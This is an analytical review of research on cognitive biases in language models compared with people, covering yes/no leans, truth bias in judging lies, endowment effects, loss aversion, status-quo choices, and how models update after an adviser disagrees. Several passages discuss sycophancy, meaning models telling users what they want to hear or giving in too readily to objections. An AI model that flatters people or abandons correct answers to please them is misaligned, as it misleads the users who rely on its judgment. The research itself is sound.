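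Tjuatja and colleagues also based their conclusion on tests that added typos to the questions or scrambled letters, changes that hardly affect people's answers. Scrambling the middle letters of words made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose the first option 29 points less often, while the leading wording had made it choose that option only 6 points more often. Because the model's answers are so unstable, its small shift in the human direction is weak evidence of a human-like bias. The three versions of Llama 2 70B provide better evidence, since typos and scrambling didn't significantly change their answers to these questions and the leading wording raised agreement by 7, 11 and 19 points.

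These models are now several generations old. Tjuatja and colleagues also tried GPT-4, but it often refused to give an opinion, and only about 21 of every 50 answers were usable.

Later studies compare "yes" and "no" on questions with known answers, where each word is correct half the time. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open-weight models from four families with questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Without instructions, all four families leaned towards "yes" on one set of questions, but three leaned towards "no" on another set, in which a short description came before each question. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed the lean of some families. A model's lean on one set of questions is therefore a poor predictor of its lean on another.

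Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found leans in both directions among 29 models, some of them much newer. Their questions concern words like "probably" and "might". For example, if someone must be at the party, is it true that they are probably there? The score is a model's accuracy when "yes" is correct minus its accuracy when "no" is correct, so a model that always says "yes" gets +1. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no":

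| Model | Lean (+ is "yes") |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | +0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.66 |

The nine models that reasoned best had fairly small leans, and seven of them leaned towards "no". Hasan and colleagues switched off written-out reasoning where they could, so models that normally reason before answering may lean less in ordinary use. Hasan and colleagues also repeat Braun's conclusion about "no", but their own results don't depend on it.

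Their results help to explain why leading questions are hard to interpret. They compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", which have the same literal meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 23.5% of the first kind and 84.5% of the second. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 10.0% to 66.4%, and the share also rose in 20 of the other 27 models. If we read the questions literally, Sonnet answered only 17.5% of the "not correct" ones correctly. But in ordinary conversation, someone who thinks the statement is correct would answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that...?" Sonnet was right more than 82% of the time on that reading, so it may have understood the questions as most people would.

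### How to measure belief in what others say

Agreeing with a questionnaire statement is different from believing another person, and psychologists measure the two separately. In a typical deception experiment, participants read or hear a mixture of honest messages and lies and say which are which. They have a truth bias if they judge more messages honest than actually are, and a lie bias if they judge fewer honest than actually are.

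Studies often report accuracy on honest messages and on lies instead of the share judged honest, but it's easy to convert one into the other. Let p be the share of messages that are honest, T the accuracy on honest messages and L the accuracy on lies. A judge calls a message honest either correctly or because of a missed lie, so:

- share judged honest = p × T + (1 − p) × (1 − L)

If half of the messages are lies, any result above 50% is a truth bias.

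Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and models about whether messages were honest. People judged 59% to 64% of the messages honest and were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The models (GPT-3.5, a version of GPT-4 and Google's LaMDA) judged 67% to 99% honest.

The size of the models' bias depended on the prompt. With a neutral question, they detected about 1% of the lies and judged 99% of the messages honest. When the prompt stated that half of the messages were deceptive, accuracy on lies rose to 44.7% and accuracy on honest messages fell to 78.0%. The models therefore judged 78.0% of honest messages and 55.3% of lies to be honest, which averages to about 67%, only slightly above the human range.

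The second figure is a fairer measure of bias because the prompt gives the true proportion of lies. A judge who isn't told the proportion has to guess it, and outside the laboratory most messages are honest. Calling nearly every hotel review genuine might therefore be quite a good strategy on a real website, even though it is a bad one when the experimenter has made half of them fake.

### Newer models and hotel reviews

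Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, repeated the experiment with eight models, using 100 genuine and 100 fake hotel reviews. Three prompts asked the same thing with different amounts of warning. The first just asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, the second said that the text might be deceptive, and the third said that half of the texts were. They paired three reasoning models with three ordinary chat models from the same companies. These are the shares judged honest:

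| Model | Type | Neutral | "Might be deceptive" | "Half are deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chat | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% |

The reasoning models labeled 59.3% of the reviews honest on average, against 71.0% for the chat models. The lower figure falls within the human range of 59% to 64%, although Barkett and colleagues describe it as still above human levels. The average isn't very informative, because DeepSeek-R1 labeled far more reviews honest than DeepSeek-V3 did, while the other two reasoning models labeled fewer honest than their chat counterparts.

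Results varied widely between models. Under the prompt that gave the true proportion, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had an exaggerated truth bias, while DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3 were closer to 50% than people usually are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a lie bias, the reverse of the human effect. Its 39% was about three standard errors below 50%, and its 29% under the second prompt was even lower. Under the neutral prompt, however, it had about the same truth bias as people, or slightly more.

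Barkett and colleagues attribute some of the truth bias to sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Their evidence is that GPT-4.1 and a few others recognised honest reviews very well and fake ones very badly. I don't think that adds anything, 

though, because any judge who calls 91% of reviews honest will get that pattern. The prompts also contained no opinion from the user for the model to flatter.

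A simpler possible explanation is that the models prefer a particular word or position. All three prompts named the dishonest option first and the honest one second, and Barkett and colleagues didn't swap them. A model that favours the last option, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Huang's moral questions, would look trusting here. Such a preference can't explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers changed completely while the order stayed the same, but it could inflate some of the figures. The reviews also date from 2011 and are probably in the models' training data. Barkett and colleagues think this contamination has a negligible effect, but they didn't test it.

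### A model that suspected almost everyone

Lie bias is clearest when models judge recordings of people rather than written reviews. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it audio or video of people talking, had it play various personas and asked it whether each speaker was lying. In some recordings, an interviewer asked people whether they had cheated.

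*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account from Michigan State University, reports that in one of the studies a model correctly identified 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths. If half of the speakers were lying, the model judged about 17% of them honest, the average of 19.5% for truthful speakers and 14.2% for liars. People in the study by Markowitz and Hancock judged around 60% honest.

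The model identified 85.8% of the liars, but this doesn't show skill at detecting lies, because it also called 80.5% of the honest speakers liars. Its overall accuracy on an even mixture of the two would be 52.7%, about the same as people's. A judge who trusts most people and one who trusts almost nobody can therefore have the same poor overall accuracy.

Gemini 1.5 Flash judged 71.7% of people's statements about their feelings toward friends to be honest, with an accuracy of 57.7%. Again assuming that half the statements were true, these figures imply that it recognised about 79% of the truths and 36% of the lies. This truth bias is somewhat larger than the human one, although the same model judged most of the people under interrogation to be lying.

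A lie bias lowers accuracy most when liars are rare. With the accuracies from the interrogations, overall accuracy would be about 26% (0.9 × 19.5 + 0.1 × 85.8) in a group where 90% of people are honest. Markowitz and Levine found that the model's accuracy was only 15.9% on a different set of interviews with a realistic proportion of liars, although people are right about these interviews more than 70% of the time.

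### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different models, so the results don't show that models became more suspicious between 2023 and 2025. Gemini 1.5 Flash's bias also changed direction within a single project, so the model alone can't explain the difference. The situation probably matters a great deal, because a hotel review or a remark about a friend gives little reason for suspicion, while an interrogation about cheating suggests that somebody already suspects the speaker. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the result as a "strong guilt bias" when people deny wrongdoing. On that reading, the model responded more to the accusation than to how people spoke.

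Levine's truth-default theory holds that people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also became less trusting when given a reason for suspicion, but they reacted much more strongly than people seem to. A single sentence about possible deception lowered the share of reviews that Claude 3.7 Sonnet believed by 37.5 percentage points, while the human figures in Markowitz and Hancock's study differed by no more than 5 points across conditions.

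The human truth bias isn't universal either. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found that people were slightly more inclined to judge online news false than true. A model that distrusted news articles would therefore resemble people, while the same distrust of hotel reviews would count as a reversal. To classify a model's bias, we need human judgments of the same material under the same instructions. Barkett and colleagues had no human participants of their own. Their newest models date from spring 2025, so these studies don't measure the truth bias of current models.

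## Do models value possessions, losses and risks as people do?

Biases about property and money are easier to score than biases about trust, because the answers are prices and bets that can be checked against a standard set by simple arithmetic. Some small models reverse the human pattern by asking less for something they own than they would pay for it. Most of the larger models tested so far treat gains and losses almost alike when betting.

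### Buying and selling prices

People tend to value a thing more once they own it, a bias known as the endowment effect. Economists measure it by comparing the lowest price at which someone would sell the thing, called willingness to accept (WTA), with the highest price at which they would buy it, called willingness to pay (WTP). The signed effect is WTA − WTP. Owning a cheap object should hardly change what it is worth to someone, so the norm is a gap of about zero, but the human gap is positive.

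In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models for selling and buying prices of small items such as a plain white mug, a notebook, an umbrella and a raffle ticket. In the selling prompt, the model had just received the item and had to state the minimum price it would accept. In the buying prompt, it did not own the item and had to state the maximum it would pay.

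Selling prices were lower than buying prices in all four models tested (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B), the reverse of the human bias. With written-out reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's selling price averaged $5.17 and its buying price $7.89, a gap of −$2.72.

The table compares these average prices with those of two invented people, one with the human bias and one without it, when the going price of a mug is $6:

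| | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Gap | If it owns a mug | If it has no mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the bias | $7.00 | $4.00 | +$3.00 | Keeps it | Does not buy |
| Person without it | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 | Sells | Does not buy |
| Qwen3-4B | $5.17 | $7.89 | −$2.72 | Sells | Buys |

The human bias makes people miss worthwhile trades, while the reversed bias could make a model lose money. A dealer could sell the model a mug for $7.89, buy it back for $5.17 and start again. However, Tak and colleagues only asked for prices, and a model that had to trade might behave differently.

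### Why a model might sell for less than it would pay

Tak and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B had interpreted selling as getting rid of something unwanted by giving it two more selling prompts. The average price was $3.84 when the owner had bought the item and now wanted to get rid of it, and $4.13 when the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy. The gift price was higher, as they expected, but both were below the $5.17 from the original prompt. If the original prompt had suggested getting rid of the item, the gift prompt should have raised the price, but the price fell by about a dollar.

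Tak and colleagues also suggest that instruction-tuned models may state a fair price instead of their own valuation. Fairness alone can't explain a negative gap, because a single fair price would be the same for buyer and seller, giving a gap of zero. A negative gap requires the model to favour the other party, by asking for less when it sells and offering more when it buys. Tak and colleagues mention concern for others alongside fairness, and the low price in the gift prompt fits with such concern.

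The words "minimum" and "maximum" could also produce the gap. If mugs usually cost between $5 and $8, a model might say $5 when asked for a minimum and $8 when asked for a maximum, without valuing the mug at all. Tak and colleagues kept the word "minimum" in all their selling prompts, so their results don't rule this out.

Psychologists reported in 2004 that sadness lowers people's selling prices and raises their buying prices, often making the gap between them negative. Tak and colleagues tried to induce sadness and disgust in Qwen3-4B, either through the prompt or by altering its internal activity. The model's gap stayed negative in all four conditions, ranging from −$1.64 to −$6.02.

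With other prompts, models value things more when they own them, as people do. He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, compared the values that models put on things such as rare books and luxury holidays when they owned them and when they did not. Ownership raised the value by 4% in GPT-4o, 23% in GPT-4o mini, 40% in Llama 3 8B and 91% in Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related, so their opposite results are probably due more to the questions than to the models.

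Smaller changes also affect the prices models give. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred willingness to pay from models' choices and found that paraphrasing the prompt made the estimates vary widely. The reversal in *Sparks of Rationality* rests mainly on one buying prompt and one selling prompt, given to fairly small open models. Researchers need to test it with other wordings and with the large commercial models before treating it as a general trait.

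### Which bets loss aversion rules out

People generally dislike losing a sum more than they like gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, expresses this with a value function:

- for a gain, v(x) = x^α
- for a loss, v(x) = −λ(−x)^β

Here x is the change in money. When the exponents α and β are below 1, each additional dollar matters less than the one before. The parameter λ (lambda) multiplies losses, so a λ of 2 makes a small loss count twice as much as an equal gain. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 and both exponents at 0.88.

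To see what λ does on its own, set both exponents to 1 and consider a fair coin toss that wins $6 or loses L dollars. Its value is ½ × 6 − ½ × λ × L, and someone who can refuse and get nothing should accept when this is positive. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave models tosses of this kind:

| Possible loss | Value at λ = 2 | Choice | Value at λ = 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
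| $2 | +1.0 | Accept | +2.0 | Accept |
| $3 | 0 | Indifferent | +1.5 | Accept |
| $4 | −1.0 | Refuse | +1.0 | Accept |
| $5 | −2.0 | Refuse | +0.5 | Accept |
| $6 | −3.0 | Refuse | 0 | Indifferent |
| $7 | −4.0 | Refuse | −0.5 | Refuse |

At λ = 1, the value is the average amount won, which is the usual norm for small stakes. Someone with λ = 2 turns down the $4 and $5 tosses even though both make money on average. A λ below 1 would be a reversed bias, and someone with a λ below about 0.86 would accept the toss at the bottom of the table, which loses money on average.

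### Loss aversion in nine models

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) estimated loss aversion (λ) for nine models in June 2026. Each model acted as 30 separate participants, who each made 30 choices between a guaranteed £0 and a coin toss with a possible gain and a possible loss, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

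Marks and Vollberg fitted the exponents α and β as well, so λ alone does not show how large a gain each model demanded. The last column below comes from solving G^α = λ × 5^β with their parameters, where G is the gain that would just balance an equally likely loss of £5:

| Model | λ | Gain that balances a £5 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.50 |
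| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £2.50 |
| People (1992 estimate) | 2.25 | £12.60 |

Seven of the nine models would require between £5.10 and £5.60, which shows very little loss aversion, if any. The other two are harder to interpret. No version of prospect theory fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well, although it looks the most human. Over all its trials, including those with only gains or only losses, it gambled 31.9% of the time when the gamble was better on average and 22.8% when it was worse, so the amounts barely affected its choices.

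GPT-4o mini seems to have gambled about half the time whatever the terms, rather than given losses less weight than gains. It took the gamble in 53.6% of trials where the gamble was worse on average and in 56.6% of those where the two options were equal. This may be why its results look like a reversal of human loss aversion, with a possible gain of £2.50 making up for a possible loss of £5.

### Ties that look like loss aversion

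Even the small departures from λ = 1 may have little to do with losses. Most of the nine models took the safe option when both options were worth the same on average. A model that is indifferent between the two still has to pick one, and a habit of picking the safe one pushes the estimate of λ above 1.

Marks and Vollberg's second experiment was about buying shares. In three of its six conditions, the model never bought a share whose possible gain equalled its possible loss. The fitted λ was 1.106, but Marks and Vollberg did not interpret it because any value slightly above 1 would have predicted the same choices.

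The same problem affects a result for GPT-4o, which also copied the loss aversion reported in papers included in its prompt. When the prompt contained no paper, Yechiam and Tarabeih put its λ at 1.09 and took this to mean that losses counted about 10% more than gains. They calculated λ by dividing the $6 gain by the smallest loss the model refused, then by the largest loss it accepted, and averaging the two. A model with no loss aversion that refuses break-even bets would get almost the same result. It would accept a possible loss of $5 but refuse one of $6, so its λ would be (6/6 + 6/5)/2 = 1.10.

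### The disputed human figure

How much the nine models differ from people depends on how loss-averse people are, which researchers disagree about. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Brown and colleagues found an average λ of 1.96 across 150 studies, and Walasek and colleagues found 1.31 across 17. Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data using only gambles with gains and losses of the same size, presented in no particular order. They found 1.07, which was not significantly different from no loss aversion. Yechiam co-wrote both this re-analysis and the paper citing it. The restriction has a purpose, though, because the range and order of the bets can influence which ones people accept.

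The table shows what each human figure implies for a coin toss that wins $6 (with both exponents again set to 1), and how many of the nine models had a higher λ:

| Human λ | Source | Largest whole-dollar loss accepted | Models with a higher λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | $2 | 0 |
| 1.96 | Brown and colleagues | $3 | 0 |
| 1.31 | Walasek and colleagues | $4 | 1 |
| 1.07 | Yechiam and Zeif | $5 | 4 |

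Most of the models show almost none of the loss aversion that people do, if the comparison uses either of the first two figures. The models are spread around the human value if it uses the last, with no general difference between models and people. Marks and Vollberg had no human participants, so they could not settle the question by giving people the same bets.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how each gain or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each outcome came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at +50 but losses of the same size at only about −25. People given a similar task rate gains and losses about equally, so this is better described as an asymmetry that people do not show in that task than as an "inversion" of loss aversion, as Marks and Vollberg call it. Some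 studies have even found that people feel small gains more strongly than small losses, and £12 is a small sum. When two of the models also rated all the outcomes together, one rated gains and losses about equally and the other rated losses slightly more intensely.

### When the estimate itself is unreliable

A model's loss-aversion coefficient, λ, can move from above 1 to below 1 when the prompt changes. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated λ at 1.54 for Qwen2.5-32B with a neutral prompt, and at 0.80 when they told the model to play as either a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly. This may not be a real reversal, because the formula probably doesn't describe the choices well. Taken together, the parameters for the named players imply that a possible gain of under $7 would make up for an equally likely loss of $50.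 *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) also found λ above 1 in some models and below 1 in others, and found that prospect theory did not describe some models' choices at all.

Some models seem not to understand the gambles they are offered. Tak and colleagues offered models coin tosses with gains and losses from $5 to $14 and fitted the chance of acceptance to a score, c + aG + bL, where G is the gain and L the loss. They calculated λ as −b/a, so if a is 0.4 and b is −0.8, λ is 2. In several models that did not write out their reasoning, b was positive, meaning that a larger possible loss made the model more likely to accept. If a is still 0.4 but b is +0.2, λ is −0.5. Tak and colleagues explain the positive b as a failure to grasp the task, which is likelier than an extreme reversed bias. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1.

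The order of the options can also make a model appear unbiased. Tak and colleagues tested ambiguity aversion, the human preference for known odds over unknown ones. Models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unstated mixture, and a red ball won the prize. Most models exaggerated the human bias, choosing the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B seemed to have no preference, but it was mostly following the order in which the options appeared.

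### Taking risks to avoid a loss

Prospect theory also predicts that people become more willing to gamble when every option is a loss. One example is a choice between a certain loss of $50 and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing. Both options lose $50 on average, so someone who cares only about averages would be indifferent. With β = 0.88, the certain loss has a value of −31.3λ and the gamble −28.8λ, so the gamble is better whatever λ is. With β = 1.1, the values are −73.9λ and −79.2λ, so the certain loss is better.

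An early study found one model on each side of this line. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine models 56 gambles, each with a list of guaranteed amounts to accept or reject in its place. Seven models failed a basic test of consistency, for instance by too often rejecting one amount, accepting a larger one and then rejecting a still larger one. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, in versions from 2023 and early 2024, passed.

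GPT-4 Turbo took risks to avoid losses, as people do. GPT-4 avoided risk, so it departed from the average-value norm in the opposite direction. Its choices could still be rational, because standard economic theory allows a general dislike of risk. The result for GPT-4 Turbo is less certain, because Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo judged losses less reliably than GPT-4 and sometimes made riskier choices than its own stated strategy called for.

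Newer models have not clearly repeated either pattern. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, once as gains and once as losses, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro closely matched an agent that maximises its average payoff. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, and their choices were less consistent than people's between the gain and loss versions.

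That inconsistency isn't evidence of an exaggerated human bias, because of how Ge and colleagues score it. They compare how often a model picks an option when the amounts are gains with how often it rejects the same option when they are losses. A person who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, as prospect theory predicts, switches options and so counts as perfectly consistent. A model that plays safe in both versions gets the lowest possible score. The low scores could therefore come from models that avoid risk everywhere, as GPT-4 may have done, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

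### Avoiding the default

Status-quo bias also seems to run backwards in some models. He and Liu asked four models to pick one of four student applicants, after telling them that Student A had previously worked with them. The score is the share of choices that went to Student A minus the average share of the other three. Without any instructions about personality, the results were:

| Model | Score | Implied share choosing Student A |
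|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.134 | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.004 | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.101 | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.320 | 1% |

The last column can be calculated from the score if the model always picks someone. If Student A's share is d, the other three average (1 − d)/3, so the score is (4d − 1)/3. The lowest possible score is −0.333, and Llama 3 70B's was close to that. Llama 3 8B chose Student A as often as chance would predict, so only the larger Llama model shows a strong negative effect. The smaller model's score became negative under four of the five personality prompts and positive under the fifth.

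These numbers agree in direction with the negative average status-quo score that Malberg and colleagues found, but they are weak evidence that models dislike defaults. The familiar applicant was always Student A, so a model that tends to skip the first option would get a negative score even if the default had no effect on its choice. He and Liu also ran a version with no familiar applicant, but the score does not subtract its results. A model may also pass over Student A because an admissions officer who picks a former colleague could look guilty of favouritism.

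## How do models treat their own choices and other people's objections?

People tend to favour evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias) and to grow more attached to an option once they have chosen it (choice-supportive bias). Several models from 2024 and 2025 show choice-supportive bias but reverse confirmation bias. They become more confident when they can see their own earlier answer, yet they give objections far more weight than agreement. The main evidence comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*.

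### Answer, advice, second answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes belongs to a city. For Ban Pa Sak, for example, the options were 16.8 and 25.3. In a second prompt, they passed on advice from another language model and let the first model change its answer. The adviser was fictitious, so they could vary three things freely:

- whether the model saw its first answer or just "xx" in its place;
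- whether the adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer;
- the adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10.

The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early reasoning model) and a small DeepSeek chat model answered fewer.

Nobody could run this experiment on people, because people remember what they said. A model has access to its first answer only if that answer is in its prompt, so hiding it removes any memory of it.

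Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence using the probabilities the model gave to "a" and "b" as the next piece of text after "My answer is:", rather than asking the model how sure it was. They rescaled these probabilities to match the model's actual accuracy as closely as possible. They tracked confidence in the first answer throughout, even when the model went on to choose the other one.

### Stubborn in one condition, easily swayed in another

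When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma 3 12B never changed its first answer when it could see it. When the first answer was hidden, the model gave a different one about 12% of the time, partly because its output is random. Across all conditions, seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although that answer contained no new information about the city.

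Disagreement had a much larger effect. Gemma 3 12B switched in 85.0% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 39.2% when it was visible. Not all of this switching is a mistake, since a model should always follow an adviser that is right 100% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the model with an ideal updater that follows Bayes' rule. If p is the confidence in the first answer and q is the adviser's accuracy, the correct new confidence is:

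- after disagreement: p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]
- after agreement: pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. An ideal updater's confidence would fall to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, so it would keep its answer. If the adviser agreed, its confidence would rise to 0.56/0.62, or about 90%.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount after disagreement, but only 1.10 times after agreement. In the example, the overreaction to disagreement turns the correct fall of 0.17 into a fall of 0.43, which leaves confidence at 0.37, and the model switches answers. When the answer was visible, the fall was about twice the correct size after Kumaran and colleagues allowed for the 0.21 boost from seeing it. Confidence in the example then ends at 0.80 − 0.34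 + 0.21 = 0.67, so the model keeps its answer and is slightly too sure of it. The model overreacts to the objection in both cases, but the boost hides this in the second.

The overreaction is also visible without these ratios. An ideal updater switches only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With the answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time at much higher levels of confidence:

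| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal updater switches below | Gemma 3 12B mostly switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most striking because the adviser's objection should have had no effect. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt included this fact.

The other models mostly behaved in the same way. In the last two columns, 1 is the correct weight. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't calculate weights for o1-preview because OpenAI doesn't release its probabilities:

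| Model | Switched after disagreement, answer hidden | Switched after disagreement, answer visible | Weight on disagreement | Weight on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

When GPT-4o could see its earlier answer, it almost always kept it if the adviser gave no answer (changing it 0.7% of the time) but usually changed it if the adviser disagreed (83.8%). The DeepSeek model switched more often after agreement than after disagreement, so it probably didn't understand the task.

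In the three models with measurable confidence, the extra weight on disagreement is a reversed confirmation bias. The boost from a visible answer is in the same direction as in people. Both classifications rely on human results from other tasks, because no people took the latitude test. The ideal updater also assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, although according to the prompt they had learned from the same data. If they share mistakes, agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes, and the models may have given too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement.

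### Does training to please users explain it?

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference fine-tuning may make models too deferential, which would explain why they give in to objections. But they doubt that sycophancy is the whole explanation, because they would expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement and disagreement alike. This argument isn't very strong, because a model that gives in too easily has nothing to concede when the adviser agrees with it. Deference could well make a model overweight disagreement more than agreement.

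A better reason for doubt is that the objection came from another model, and the user expressed no opinion. But the user passed the objection on and added that the model could change its answer, which may have come across as a hint. Including a model without preference fine-tuning would have been a more direct test, but none of the experiments did so.

Deference can't explain why models hold on to an answer they can see, and neither can simple copying. Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the wrong answers but only 8.8% of the correct ones, so it was still using the question. The effect also depends on the answer being the model's own, or at least being presented that way. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size, the effect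 disappeared, with 33.2% of answers changing when visible and 31.3% when hidden.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same preference with a simpler design. They placed an answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's turn, kept the rest of the prompt identical, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and all six models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average gap was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the model had to express its confidence. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest gaps, from 1.5 to 11 points, while one of Qwen3 30B's gaps reached 46 points.

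Much of this extra confidence was misplaced, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Their result also counts against sycophancy as a general explanation, since a model that mainly flattered users would be more confident in the user's answer. But they gave the models no objections, so their results support the human-like half of the pattern, while the evidence for the reversed half still comes from the models in the table above.

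### Essays about Putin

Writing in favour of a view can also change what people say they believe. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. In a classic experiment on it, people write an essay supporting a position they oppose. According to textbook accounts, their attitude then moves towards the essay's position, mainly if they feel they chose to write it. Someone who was ordered to write it can explain the essay by the order, and so has no conflict to resolve.

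Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on GPT-4o. In the first of two studies, they had it write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. They then told it that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked it four questions about Putin, answered on seven-point scales. GPT-4o rated him higher after writing a favourable essay and lower after a critical one.

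The second study added the element of choice. In one half, the prompt ordered GPT-4o to write a particular kind of essay. In the other, it said that GPT-4o could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. These are the average ratings from 900 conversations, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
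| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Orders alone produced about three quarters of the larger gap in ratings, and the apparent choice added the rest. Measured from the neutral essay, choice added nearly the same amount to the effect of a favourable essay (0.29) as to that of a critical one (0.27). Choice can seem to matter more for favourable essays because ratings after the neutral essay also rose slightly with choice.

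GPT-4o may have shown the choice effect because it wrote better essays when it could "choose" and found them more persuasive. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and positivity, and the effect remained after they adjusted for these ratings. However, the "free choice" prompt, unlike the other prompt, also explained which essay the researchers needed and why, and a model may respond to any such change in wording.

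### Are the effects larger than in people?

The difference between ratings after favourable and critical essays was d = 3.23 when the model was ordered to write a given essay and d = 4.18 when it was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous and say that human research doesn't produce effects this large. That comparison is misleading, because d divides the difference by the spread of the answers, and one model answering the same question repeatedly gives much more uniform answers than a group of different people. For example, a shift of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale would give a d of 3.75 if the model's answers had a standard deviation of 0.4, but a d of 1 if people's answers had a standard deviation of 1.5.

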